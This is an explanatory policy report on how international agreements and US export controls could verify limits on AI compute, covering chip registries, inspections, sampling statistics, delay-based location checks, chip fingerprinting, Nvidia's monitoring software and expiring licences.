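### What happens when algorithms improve

At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the cluster inspectors have to find shrinks by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s today, it would take about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two, 370 after three and 120 after four. In a little over four years, inspectors would be looking for shipping containers instead of buildings with cooling towers.

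Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make an agreement's limits obsolete with little warning.

The draft's restrictions on research would slow this progress. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only approved techniques, and inspectors would check the code. Elsewhere the authorities would rely on interviews, informants and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. It would become harder if AI systems took over much of the work.

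After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year under their treaty. At that rate, the number of H100s needed would take about 11 years to fall from 10,000 to 100, instead of four. The 50% rate is an assumption about how well the treaty's restrictions would work, but the comparison shows how much time they might gain.

Negotiators could also lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the limits for up to 30 days in an emergency. The United States and China would have to approve any extension. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit on unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight.

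Lower thresholds would keep weaker clusters under monitoring only if inspectors could find them, and there are many more small sites to check than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, compared with at most 1,325 above 10 megawatts. A lower threshold would also not slow a cluster owner who was already ignoring the higher one. If progress continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

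## Registries, inspections and audits

Hidden clusters are hard to find, so most proposals also try to stop chips from disappearing. Their main tool is a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and location, updated whenever any of these changes. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible within a year. Ansari thinks that a registry needs some engineering work but no new research, and that governments could begin physical inspections immediately.

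### What a registry records

A chip would enter the registry at the factory, under an identity that is hard to copy or remove. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, where software and an inspector can read it. That is safer than a number on the server's case or circuit board, because stickers peel off and repair shops in China already move parts between boards.

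At the first sale, the seller would report the buyer and the building that will house the chip. Each resale or move would add a new owner or address to the record. Requiring both sides to confirm each sale is safest, because a seller reporting alone can claim to have sold chips to a company that never received them, and if reporting is left to the buyer, one who plans to smuggle the chips can leave the purchase unreported.

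Registries also need to record repairs, because chips often leave data centres for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the owners of ten million chips would replace 45,000 a year. If a registry didn't require proof that a chip was broken, smugglers could report many diverted chips as broken without standing out. The last entry records the chip's destruction, which under the Scher draft would count only once officials had certified it.

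### Four designs

Shavit's "chip-owner directory" is meant for governments that want to check each other's training runs. An international consortium of governments would watch the factories that can make suitable chips. Each company that handled the unfinished chips would answer to the consortium for any that went missing before it passed them on. Once a finished chip reached its owner, the directory would list the owner's name beside the chip's number. Individuals who bought a few chips could be exempt.

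*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) proposes a registry for American export controls. Anyone who exported restricted chips, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country would send BIS the chips' serial numbers and models, the end user's name and the facility's address. American exporters of high-performance computers had to file similar reports under a 1996 rule that is no longer in use.

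Grunewald and Aird acknowledge that their registry would not include chips sold inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy one there and ship it out under a false label. They thought smugglers would find it easier to buy abroad, but prosecutors say Hao Global, the Houston company that pleaded guilty to smuggling, later bought from an American supplier. BIS could close this gap by requiring reports of domestic sales, though Grunewald and Aird were unsure whether it has the authority.

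Grunewald and Fist propose a leaner version, with draft legal text that they say BIS could adopt under its existing powers and budget. The rule would cover changes of owner or location that involve a foreign place or company and more than 100 items within three months. The owner before the transfer would have to email BIS a spreadsheet by the end of the following month.

Smugglers could exploit the threshold of 100 items. The draft uses a legal category that includes whole servers, so 100 servers with eight chips each, or 800 chips, might need no report. The draft also doesn't say whether the threshold applies to each seller or each buyer. If it applies to each buyer, a network of shell companies could place many small orders without triggering a report.

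A fourth proposal would give the register to an international non-profit organisation. Buyer and seller would both confirm each sale within about a week, and the register would be public by default. The chip's maker would pay a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% of the price, which later owners would get back in yearly instalments. If nobody claimed the deposit, the organisation would know that the chip might be missing. The deposit would be better at revealing smuggling than deterring it, since the profit from smuggling a chip can be far larger than the deposit. A front company could also keep claiming deposits on chips it no longer had, unless somebody checked that the chips were still there.

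| Design | Who reports | Who may look | What happens when a chip cannot be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each holder from the factory onwards, then the owner | Participating governments | The last holder is responsible during production; the consortium investigates large losses later |
| Grunewald and Aird | Exporters, re-exporters and foreign resellers | BIS | BIS investigates and can penalise the owner |
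| Grunewald and Fist | The owner before the transfer | BIS | The owner marks the chip as lost; BIS can fine or blacklist those who fail to report |
| International non-profit | Buyer and seller | Everyone, by default | The organisation investigates large losses; the owner may forfeit part of the deposit |

All four designs depend on the people who handle the chips to report honestly. For example, Grunewald and Fist's spreadsheet has a field for chips "declared lost", but the draft doesn't require BIS to investigate these losses, so a smuggler could report a diverted batch as lost. Grunewald and Aird concede that resellers would have little incentive to report sales if BIS never checked the records, so they recommend combining the registry with random inspections.

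### Testing the record against the hardware

Avellar and Grunewald compare checks that could be ready within about a year. They consider three kinds of opponent, which are well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers whose main business is diverting chips. A check rates "high" if all three would find it hard to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated opponent could get round it, and "low" if a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on tests.

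| Method | Effectiveness | In use already? | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | low | in a similar form | not invasive |
| On-site inspection | high | yes | invasive |
| Fixed cameras | medium | in a similar form | relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthrough | medium | in a similar form | relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | high | no | relatively invasive |

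An auditor traces documents by picking a random sample of chips and following each one through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. Much of this work could be automated, and it can show whether an American company is selling directly to a forbidden customer. But smugglers can forge papers. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are the buyer's statements about itself. They are especially weak evidence because a buyer who plans to divert the goods will not admit it.

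Before an on-site inspection, the owner would send a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who would meet the inspectors. The inspectors would then find a random sample of the listed chips, look for labels that somebody had moved, and check that the equipment worked. Even without a list, a visit can expose crude fraud, for example if a building is obviously too small for the chips its owner has bought. Inspections are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for cases where another check had raised suspicion.

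Video is cheaper. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident containers, and UN inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands in Iraq. A data centre could have fixed cameras, or its staff could carry a camera around while an auditor told them where to take it. The main danger is a fake feed, which AI can now generate in real time. Auditors could make faking harder by placing each fixed camera in view of another, or by asking staff, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

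Random return requests would let BIS inspect chips without sending inspectors to their owners. BIS would choose serial numbers from the registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by a major courier to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine the chips and return them, and BIS could lend the owners replacements in the meantime. If a chip didn't arrive, BIS would investigate. These sites would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

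The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the right country. But 48 hours may be long enough to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur and hand it to a courier there. A smuggler who still controlled the chips might manage this for a few. It would be much harder for a broker who had sold thousands to different buyers and had to get a particular one back.

Shavit suggests a similar option for owners who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. They could remove the storage drives from a server and send the rest to a neutral inspection site. Rival states would probably find this easier to accept than sending chips to an American embassy.

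### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to see every chip. If they choose chips at random from the registry, and every check gives the right answer, then:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^sample size

| Share of registered chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
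| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Nvidia initially failed to find 37% of Megaspeed's imported chips at Megaspeed's data centres. With that share missing, checking ten chips at random would find at least one missing 99% of the time, but it wouldn't show whether the missing chips were in China or in a nearby warehouse.

Grunewald and Aird calculate that BIS would need 500 checks to detect 10,000 missing chips among a million, or 4,600 checks if there were ten million chips. They say these checks would give 90% confidence, but under their formula the confidence is about 99%. Around 230 and 2,300 checks would be enough for 90%.

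The number of random checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips missing, so smuggling is harder to detect when the missing chips belong to a large stock that is otherwise accounted for. If 1,000 chips are missing from a company that registered 2,000, five checks have a 97% chance of detecting a missing chip. If the same 1,000 are missing from a pool of ten million, inspectors need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance. They would therefore do better to sample each owner separately and check suspicious owners most heavily.

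A cheating government could get around this by taking a few chips from each of many companies. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole stock, which requires many more checks. Low limits on cluster size are also hard to enforce by sampling. Inspectors would have to check more than a sixth of the chips at a site with 100,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing that 16 had left.

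Shavit's own calculation is about detecting forbidden training runs, not missing chips. Under that plan, new firmware would make each chip occasionally save traces of the model in its memory, and inspectors would look for a chip that had taken part in a forbidden run. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. A lower limit requires more checks, so the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take roughly 2,300 inspectors.

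### Replicas and copied serial numbers

The sampling formula assumes that inspectors can always tell a real chip from a fake. If they can't, it becomes:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − share missing × chance that a check exposes a fake)^sample size

If an owner has replaced 37% of the registered chips with replicas, and checking a replica has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, ten checks have only a 31% chance of exposing at least one. It takes about 120 checks to get back to 99%. If inspectors only read labels and the labels are perfect copies, no number of checks will help. The people who allegedly staged the replica servers in the Supermicro case were exploiting this weakness.

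Avellar and Grunewald discuss the Supermicro case but still rate on-site inspection "high". The rating makes sense only if inspectors do more than look at the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers as a quick screen and confirming the result with attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The inspector switches the server on and sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key. A replica without a working chip could not produce a signature, and a different chip with a copied label would sign with the wrong key. Attestation would also prevent an owner from presenting one chip under several serial numbers.

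Attestation takes time, particularly for servers still in boxes. Inspectors would have to unpack a server and power it up, or take it somewhere with the right equipment. Many older chips also lack the security features needed for attestation.

A capable state might extract a chip's key and use it to impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand such an attack. Shavit expects most attacks on the hardware to leave physical damage, so inspectors should physically examine the chip as well as check its cryptographic response.

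### Chips with users in another country

An inspector may find every chip in its registered place and still not know who is using it, because a company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Such rentals don't affect a count of chips, but they matter for a limit on training and for the American rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Grunewald and Fist's notification rule would not identify these users, because its definition of a change of ownership excludes loans and leases. The proposed non-profit register would record rentals as well as sales, with less detail for low-risk customers.

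Without such a record, regulators depend on what sellers and cloud companies know about their customers. In a "know your customer" check, which banks also use, the company collects a customer's legal name, owners, directors and intended use of the chips, and checks the names against government lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can trace chains of ownership through public filings and, if the filings are complete, reveal that a new firm in Singapore belongs to a restricted Chinese group. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks "medium" and note that the checks screen customers before a sale but don't monitor them afterwards.

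They give a "low" rating to checking whether a customer's stated use fits its line of business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should attract questions, but a front company can choose a business that makes heavy use look normal.

An audit of cloud capacity shows how much compute each customer has received. The provider calculates:

compute used = peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

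For example, a customer that uses 1,000 H100s for 30 days, at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, receives about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the Scher draft's limit. Auditors can compare this figure with the customer's bills and allocation logs, and they can compare the total for all customers with the chip-hours the provider sold. Ansari considers this kind of monitoring possible now, since providers already collect most of the data for billing. Providers could also flag customers who approached a threshold, and they wouldn't need to look at the customers' code or data to do so.

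These audits show how much computing was used and the name on the account, but not what the customer trained or who was actually using the account. The provider also supplies the logs, so a dishonest provider could alter them. With the twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose, a customer could finish a month-long training run well before anyone reviewed it.

A customer can also split its work among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. To catch this, providers would have to share information, as American banks do to detect fraud. Avellar and Grunewald rate capacity audits "medium".

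### Who would do the checking

BIS has few people for this work. In 2021 it carried out about 1,000 end-use checks across all the goods it controls, about nine-tenths of them after shipment. According to Grunewald and Fist, six of its officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* says one officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit which found that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

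BIS is getting more money, but it may not be enough. In testimony published by the US Department of Commerce (2026), BIS thanked Congress for additional resources but described its resources as "spread thin". Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $235 million, and it requested $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget.

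The request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to Torres Trade Law, which also reports that investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* adds that the number of export control officers abroad would grow from 25 to more than 65. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would leave BIS short of resources.

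A registry with random inspections would cost relatively little. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated $10 million to $12 million a year, mostly for staff, which is about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget. They expected each exporting company to need roughly one full-time employee for the reports. But their estimate predates the large increase in chip sales, and BIS would still have to follow up on the inspectors' findings.

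Private auditors could take on some of the work. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire an auditing firm accredited by BIS. The firms would use on-site inspections and other methods to look for diversion, and would compete to find cheaper ways to detect it. BIS could then supervise a limited number of auditors instead of trying to visit every data centre. BIS has not yet set up an accreditation system.

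The company under inspection would choose and pay its inspector, so an auditor who finds missing chips may lose the customer. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand staffed audits of its suppliers and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations. Clothing factories differ greatly from data centres, but the result is a reason to be careful about outsourcing. Unless they risk losing accreditation, the cheapest auditors might also be the least thorough. BIS could therefore repeat a random sample of the private inspections and withdraw accreditation from firms that had missed something obvious.

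### Chips already missing

A registry started now would not list chips that smugglers have already diverted, so random sampling from it would miss them. Grunewald and Fist's rule, for instance, would apply only to transfers after a set date. Shavit acknowledges that governments may be unable to locate many chips already sold. Anyone who held enough of these chips could complete a training run unseen, so inspectors could reliably detect only runs too large to be done on them.

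The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq. Its early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to consider all the information it had about a state's nuclear capabilities. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that inspections of AI chips should likewise be part of a wider system.

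If old sales records included serial numbers, inspectors could at least use them to identify the companies last known to have held the missing chips. If one of those chips later appeared in a repair shop or a seized shipment, investigators could use its serial number to find its last recorded sale.

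## Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can visit a data centre only occasionally. Between visits, a server could send each chip a signal over the internet and time the reply to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server. Most proposals combine this check with a registry and have inspectors investigate chips that fail.

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to checking a chip's location, because GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) cites researchers who built a GPS-spoofing attack for about $200. A chip's internet address is also easy to disguise. Timing a signal gives a less precise location, typically to within 10 to 1,000 km, but no one can cheat by making the signal travel faster than light.

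### How the check works

The method, called delay-based location verification, relies on the private key that a chip uses for attestation. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, can recognise signatures made with that key. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
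3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest possible distance.

The number is different every time, so the owner cannot record an old answer and replay it. The distance follows from a simple formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. The processing time is the time the chip takes to produce its signature. Inspectors should subtract only the shortest time any chip could take. If they subtract one millisecond too many, a chip can be 100 km further away than they think, or 150 km if its signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

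Most AI chips cannot run this exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages. An undated outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, warns that this processor must be able to relay the chip's signatures but not produce them. The outline also recommends about 20 measurements in a row, of which the landmark uses the shortest, because congestion can only add delay.

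Suppose a chip's owner has declared that it is in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore sends it a request and receives the answer within 5 milliseconds, not counting processing time. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. If the owner had a faster radio or laser link, the signal could approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and the limit would be 750 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China in either case.

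| Round trip, less processing time | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Does it rule out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km | yes |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km | yes |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | only if the signal went through fibre |
| 50 milliseconds | 5,000 km | 7,500 km | no |

The 5-millisecond answer doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. It could also be in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

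The assumed signal speed matters more where China is closer. Brass and Aarne use measured internet delays to test a landmark in Osaka. They take the one-way delay from Tokyo as about 4.7 milliseconds, which puts a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be about 1,400 km, and a circle of that radius around Osaka includes part of north-eastern China. Brass and Aarne expect this stricter assumption would fail to clear many chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half. In this example, a landmark in Tokyo would probably solve the problem.

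### Slow answers and extra landmarks

A fast answer proves that a chip is near, but a slow one can also come from a nearby chip, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

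An owner can also delay the answer on purpose. The delay enlarges the circle of possible locations, which can hide where the chip is but cannot show that it is outside a forbidden country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that regulators set a time limit and treat any chip that misses it as possibly in a forbidden country. Honest owners with bad connections would also miss the limit. The undated outline recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days and reporting a chip only if the results are consistently suspicious.

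Each additional landmark draws another circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. In the Malaysian example, suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur received an answer within half a millisecond. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be at most 75 km from the city, so it would be in Malaysia. The nearest landmark usually narrows the location most. The others help if one connection is slow or if someone has tampered with a landmark. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent location by about 700 km.

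Some methods are more precise because they replace the physical limit with an estimate of how delay usually relates to distance in the landmarks' region. They make this estimate by timing signals between the landmarks. The undated outline cites tests that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

These estimates are easier to manipulate because they assume that the owner uses ordinary internet routes. A smuggler could lease dark fibre, unused cable that carries signals more directly. Brass and Aarne roughly estimate that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which the owner of a large cluster could afford. Signals in dark fibre still cannot exceed the speed of light in fibre, so the safest approach is to clear chips using that physical limit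 and use the estimates to choose which chips to investigate.

### Cost and a field test

Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that "several dozen" landmarks would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, figures they called extremely tentative.

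Later estimates are higher. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published Brass and Aarne's work, now expects 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year. Avellar and Grunewald use the resulting annual cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million, on top of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the software built into the chip. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 500 H100s. Regulators could rent servers instead of buying them, and a demonstration with H100s used Google's cloud.

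*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed field test. Alpay and Alpay rented a B200 from a cloud provider and timed its connection to probes of RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at known places. They discarded one of the 169 probes that responded because its result was physically impossible. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest probe's round trip of 0.79 milliseconds put the machine at most 79 km away from it.

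Precision depended on how close the probes were. With an older V100 chip, 167 probes placed the machine within 270 km of its declared site and again ruled out all 11 false locations. An earlier test received answers from only 30 landmarks. Its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and it could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine supposedly in Sofia.

The results suggest that a dense network of landmarks can confirm a chip's country in many places. But the probes timed the server's network connection, while a separate program identified the chip. A cheat could therefore have put an ordinary server at the claimed site and forwarded the program's queries to a chip elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay recommend the method for owners who cooperate.

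An international agreement would need more precision than export controls, for which the US government mainly wants to know whether a chip is outside China. Under an agreement, China would lawfully hold many chips, and inspectors would want to know whether each was still in its declared building. With a 79 km circle, they could detect a chip's move from Shanghai to Inner Mongolia, but not its move to a warehouse across town. Inspectors would also need landmarks near Chinese data centres, and Chinese authorities could get physical access to those landmarks.

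### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored, when much of the known smuggling has taken place, including the alleged Supermicro scheme.

A deadline would let inspectors detect missing chips by their failure to respond. If every chip had to respond from its declared site within, say, 60 days of delivery, the servers missing from the Supermicro buyer's warehouses would all have failed the check at once, despite the replicas. Inspectors would have learned that tens of thousands of chips were missing, though not where they were. The same check would have flagged the 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed.

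Chips may also fail to respond for innocent reasons, including repairs, power cuts and firewalls that block the landmark's signals. Some sensitive data centres have no internet connection at all, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how the method could work there. If only 1% of ten million registered chips had not responded by a deadline, inspectors would have 100,000 chips to ask about. They would have to concentrate on large groups of unresponsive chips and on owners whose explanations kept changing.

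Older chips are another gap. The H100 already has a suitable key, and the demonstration shows that the basic method can work on it, but it would still need new firmware. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that writing this firmware should not take Nvidia much work. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the whole system could be running in as little as six months.

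Getting owners to install the update is harder. A company with smuggled H100s has no reason to install it, and its chips will keep working without it. An agreement could treat refusing the update as a violation if the chips are registered, but nobody would notice a missing reply from an unregistered chip, because no landmark is set up to check for one. Location checks are therefore mainly useful for noticing when registered chips disappear, and are of little use for finding chips that disappeared earlier.

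### Copied keys and decoys

Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to China and leaves an ordinary computer behind to answer the landmark in Singapore. If the computer has to forward each random number to the chip, the signal must travel to China and back, and the delay exposes the trick. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's private key and copied it to the computer, the computer can sign the number itself and answer within a few milliseconds, so the landmark records the chip as being in Malaysia.

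Nvidia's key is difficult to extract because, as Petrie notes, it is very small and located on the chip itself. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its security system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They suggest that an attacker could use a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip and modify its circuits, or a laser scanning microscope.

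Every chip has its own key, so the attacker would have to repeat the work for each one. That probably makes the attack impractical for a broker who sells a few hundred chips. But a government could spread the cost of developing a method over a large stock of chips, and one decoy computer might hold the keys of many chips.

Researchers differ on how secure this makes the method overall. Avellar and Grunewald rate it "high", even against organisations linked to a state. Brass and Aarne think motivated and sophisticated opponents could probably get round it. They place treaty verification in their most demanding category, in which cheats have large resources and don't mind being discovered. Their view is the better guide for an agreement between rival states, though the higher rating seems reasonable for commercial smugglers.

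### Identifying chips by their flaws

Tee and Happel propose a method that doesn't need the key. Every chip leaves the factory with small differences in its circuits, which affect the order in which its parts finish a task. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, records the order in which they reach it, and repeats the race many times. The resulting pattern serves as a fingerprint.

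The program starts from a number that the landmark chooses, called a seed, and each seed gives a different fingerprint. If the fingerprint never changed, a cheat could record it and replay it. The manufacturer would record a chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it, and the landmark would later use each seed once.

Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on 24 rented H200 GPUs, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the reference and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

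This is a better test of identity than Alpay and Alpay's, which also distinguished chips by their timing but compared two different products. However, the newer test is still small. If its 1.2% error rate held for a million chips, each round of single-run checks would misidentify 12,000 of them, and similar chips would be harder to tell apart in a larger group. Tee and Happel also don't yet know whether a fingerprint stays the same after a chip is moved, as it ages, or when it runs at a different temperature.

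Recording the answers would also take time. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds. At eight reference runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, the manufacturer would need about an hour and 40 minutes for each chip.

The length of a run is a more serious problem for measuring distance. A 1% variation in 2.9 seconds is 29 milliseconds. In the distance formula, that corresponds to:

200 km per millisecond × 29 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 2,900 km

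If a chip's owner made the program run 1% faster, for instance by raising the chip's clock speed, the chip could be up to 4,350 km farther away than it appeared, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Hainan could therefore pass for one in Singapore. To limit the error to 500 km, the landmark's operator would have to know the program's shortest possible running time to within 5 milliseconds, or 0.17%.

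The fingerprint itself has to be fast, or at least extremely regular in its timing. If a quick signature measured the distance and a slow fingerprint confirmed the identity, a decoy in Malaysia with a copied key could sign quickly while the real chip in China produced the fingerprint. Tee and Happel describe their program as a proof of concept and suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a cheater could not prepare for all of them.

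### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring large groups of its GPUs. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, reported that the software could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, and that the feature would come first to the Blackwell generation.

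The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A small program, which the owner installs on each server, sends Nvidia data on temperature, power use and faults. According to Nvidia, the program can read this data but cannot change the server's settings, and its code is public. The service can also check daily that each chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. Version 1.9 added clearer names for the location fields, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

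The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but attestation doesn't work on Hopper chips. These include the H100 and H200, which make up much of the smuggled stock. Without attestation, Nvidia has much weaker evidence that the data came from the chip in question.

Until recently the software was optional for everyone. Under measures Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026, specialised cloud providers outside the United States, known as neoclouds, must use it. Nvidia says the aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The providers will have to show where their GPUs are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier described a report that cloud companies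 in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even 100,000 Blackwells would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a twelfth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The new requirement should increase the number of GPUs covered. It would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but not to a shell company that never opens a data centre.

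Nvidia's software is the closest thing to a working system, and using it could reveal how often chips fail the check even when they are where their owners say they are. However, Nvidia runs the servers and receives the results. An agreement would need landmarks and records that both sides could inspect, and equivalent software for Huawei's chips.

### Licences that expire

A location check can show that a chip is missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Some researchers therefore want chips to stop or slow down unless somebody regularly renews their permission to run.

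O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, a design by Petrie (2024). Each licence is a small digital file, unrelated to an export licence, that allows a chip to do a certain amount of work. A meter on the chip measures that work. Petrie favours counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner loads a new licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can get the file elsewhere and copy it across.

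Each licence has several protections against fraud:

- The provider signs it with a private key, and the chip checks the signature, so the owner cannot forge one.
- It has a number that rises with each new licence, so the owner cannot use an old one again.
- It names a particular chip, so the owner cannot use it on others.

The provider could renew a chip's licence only after the chip had passed a location check or an inspector had seen it. A smuggled chip's licence would then expire wherever the chip was. This would be a major improvement on location checks alone, because the chip would become less useful even if inspectors never found it.

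A cluster of 6,600 H100s could reach the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 42 hours. If each chip had a licence for 30 days of full use, the cluster could complete 17 such runs. To prevent even one, licences would have to last less than 42 hours, and any interruption in the supply of new licences would then quickly shut down compliant data centres.

Slowing chips down may not be enough either. Ansari describes a version in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the same 6,600 chips would still reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 175 days, though they would need almost 500 years to reach a looser limit of 10^27 FLOP.

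A smuggler who fooled the location check could also get around expiring licences. If a decoy with a copied key passed the check in Malaysia, the provider would issue a valid licence, which the smuggler could send to the real chip in China. O'Gara and colleagues add that an owner might tamper with the meter or bypass the part that slows the chip. Anyone who stole the provider's signing key could issue licences for every chip that accepted that key.

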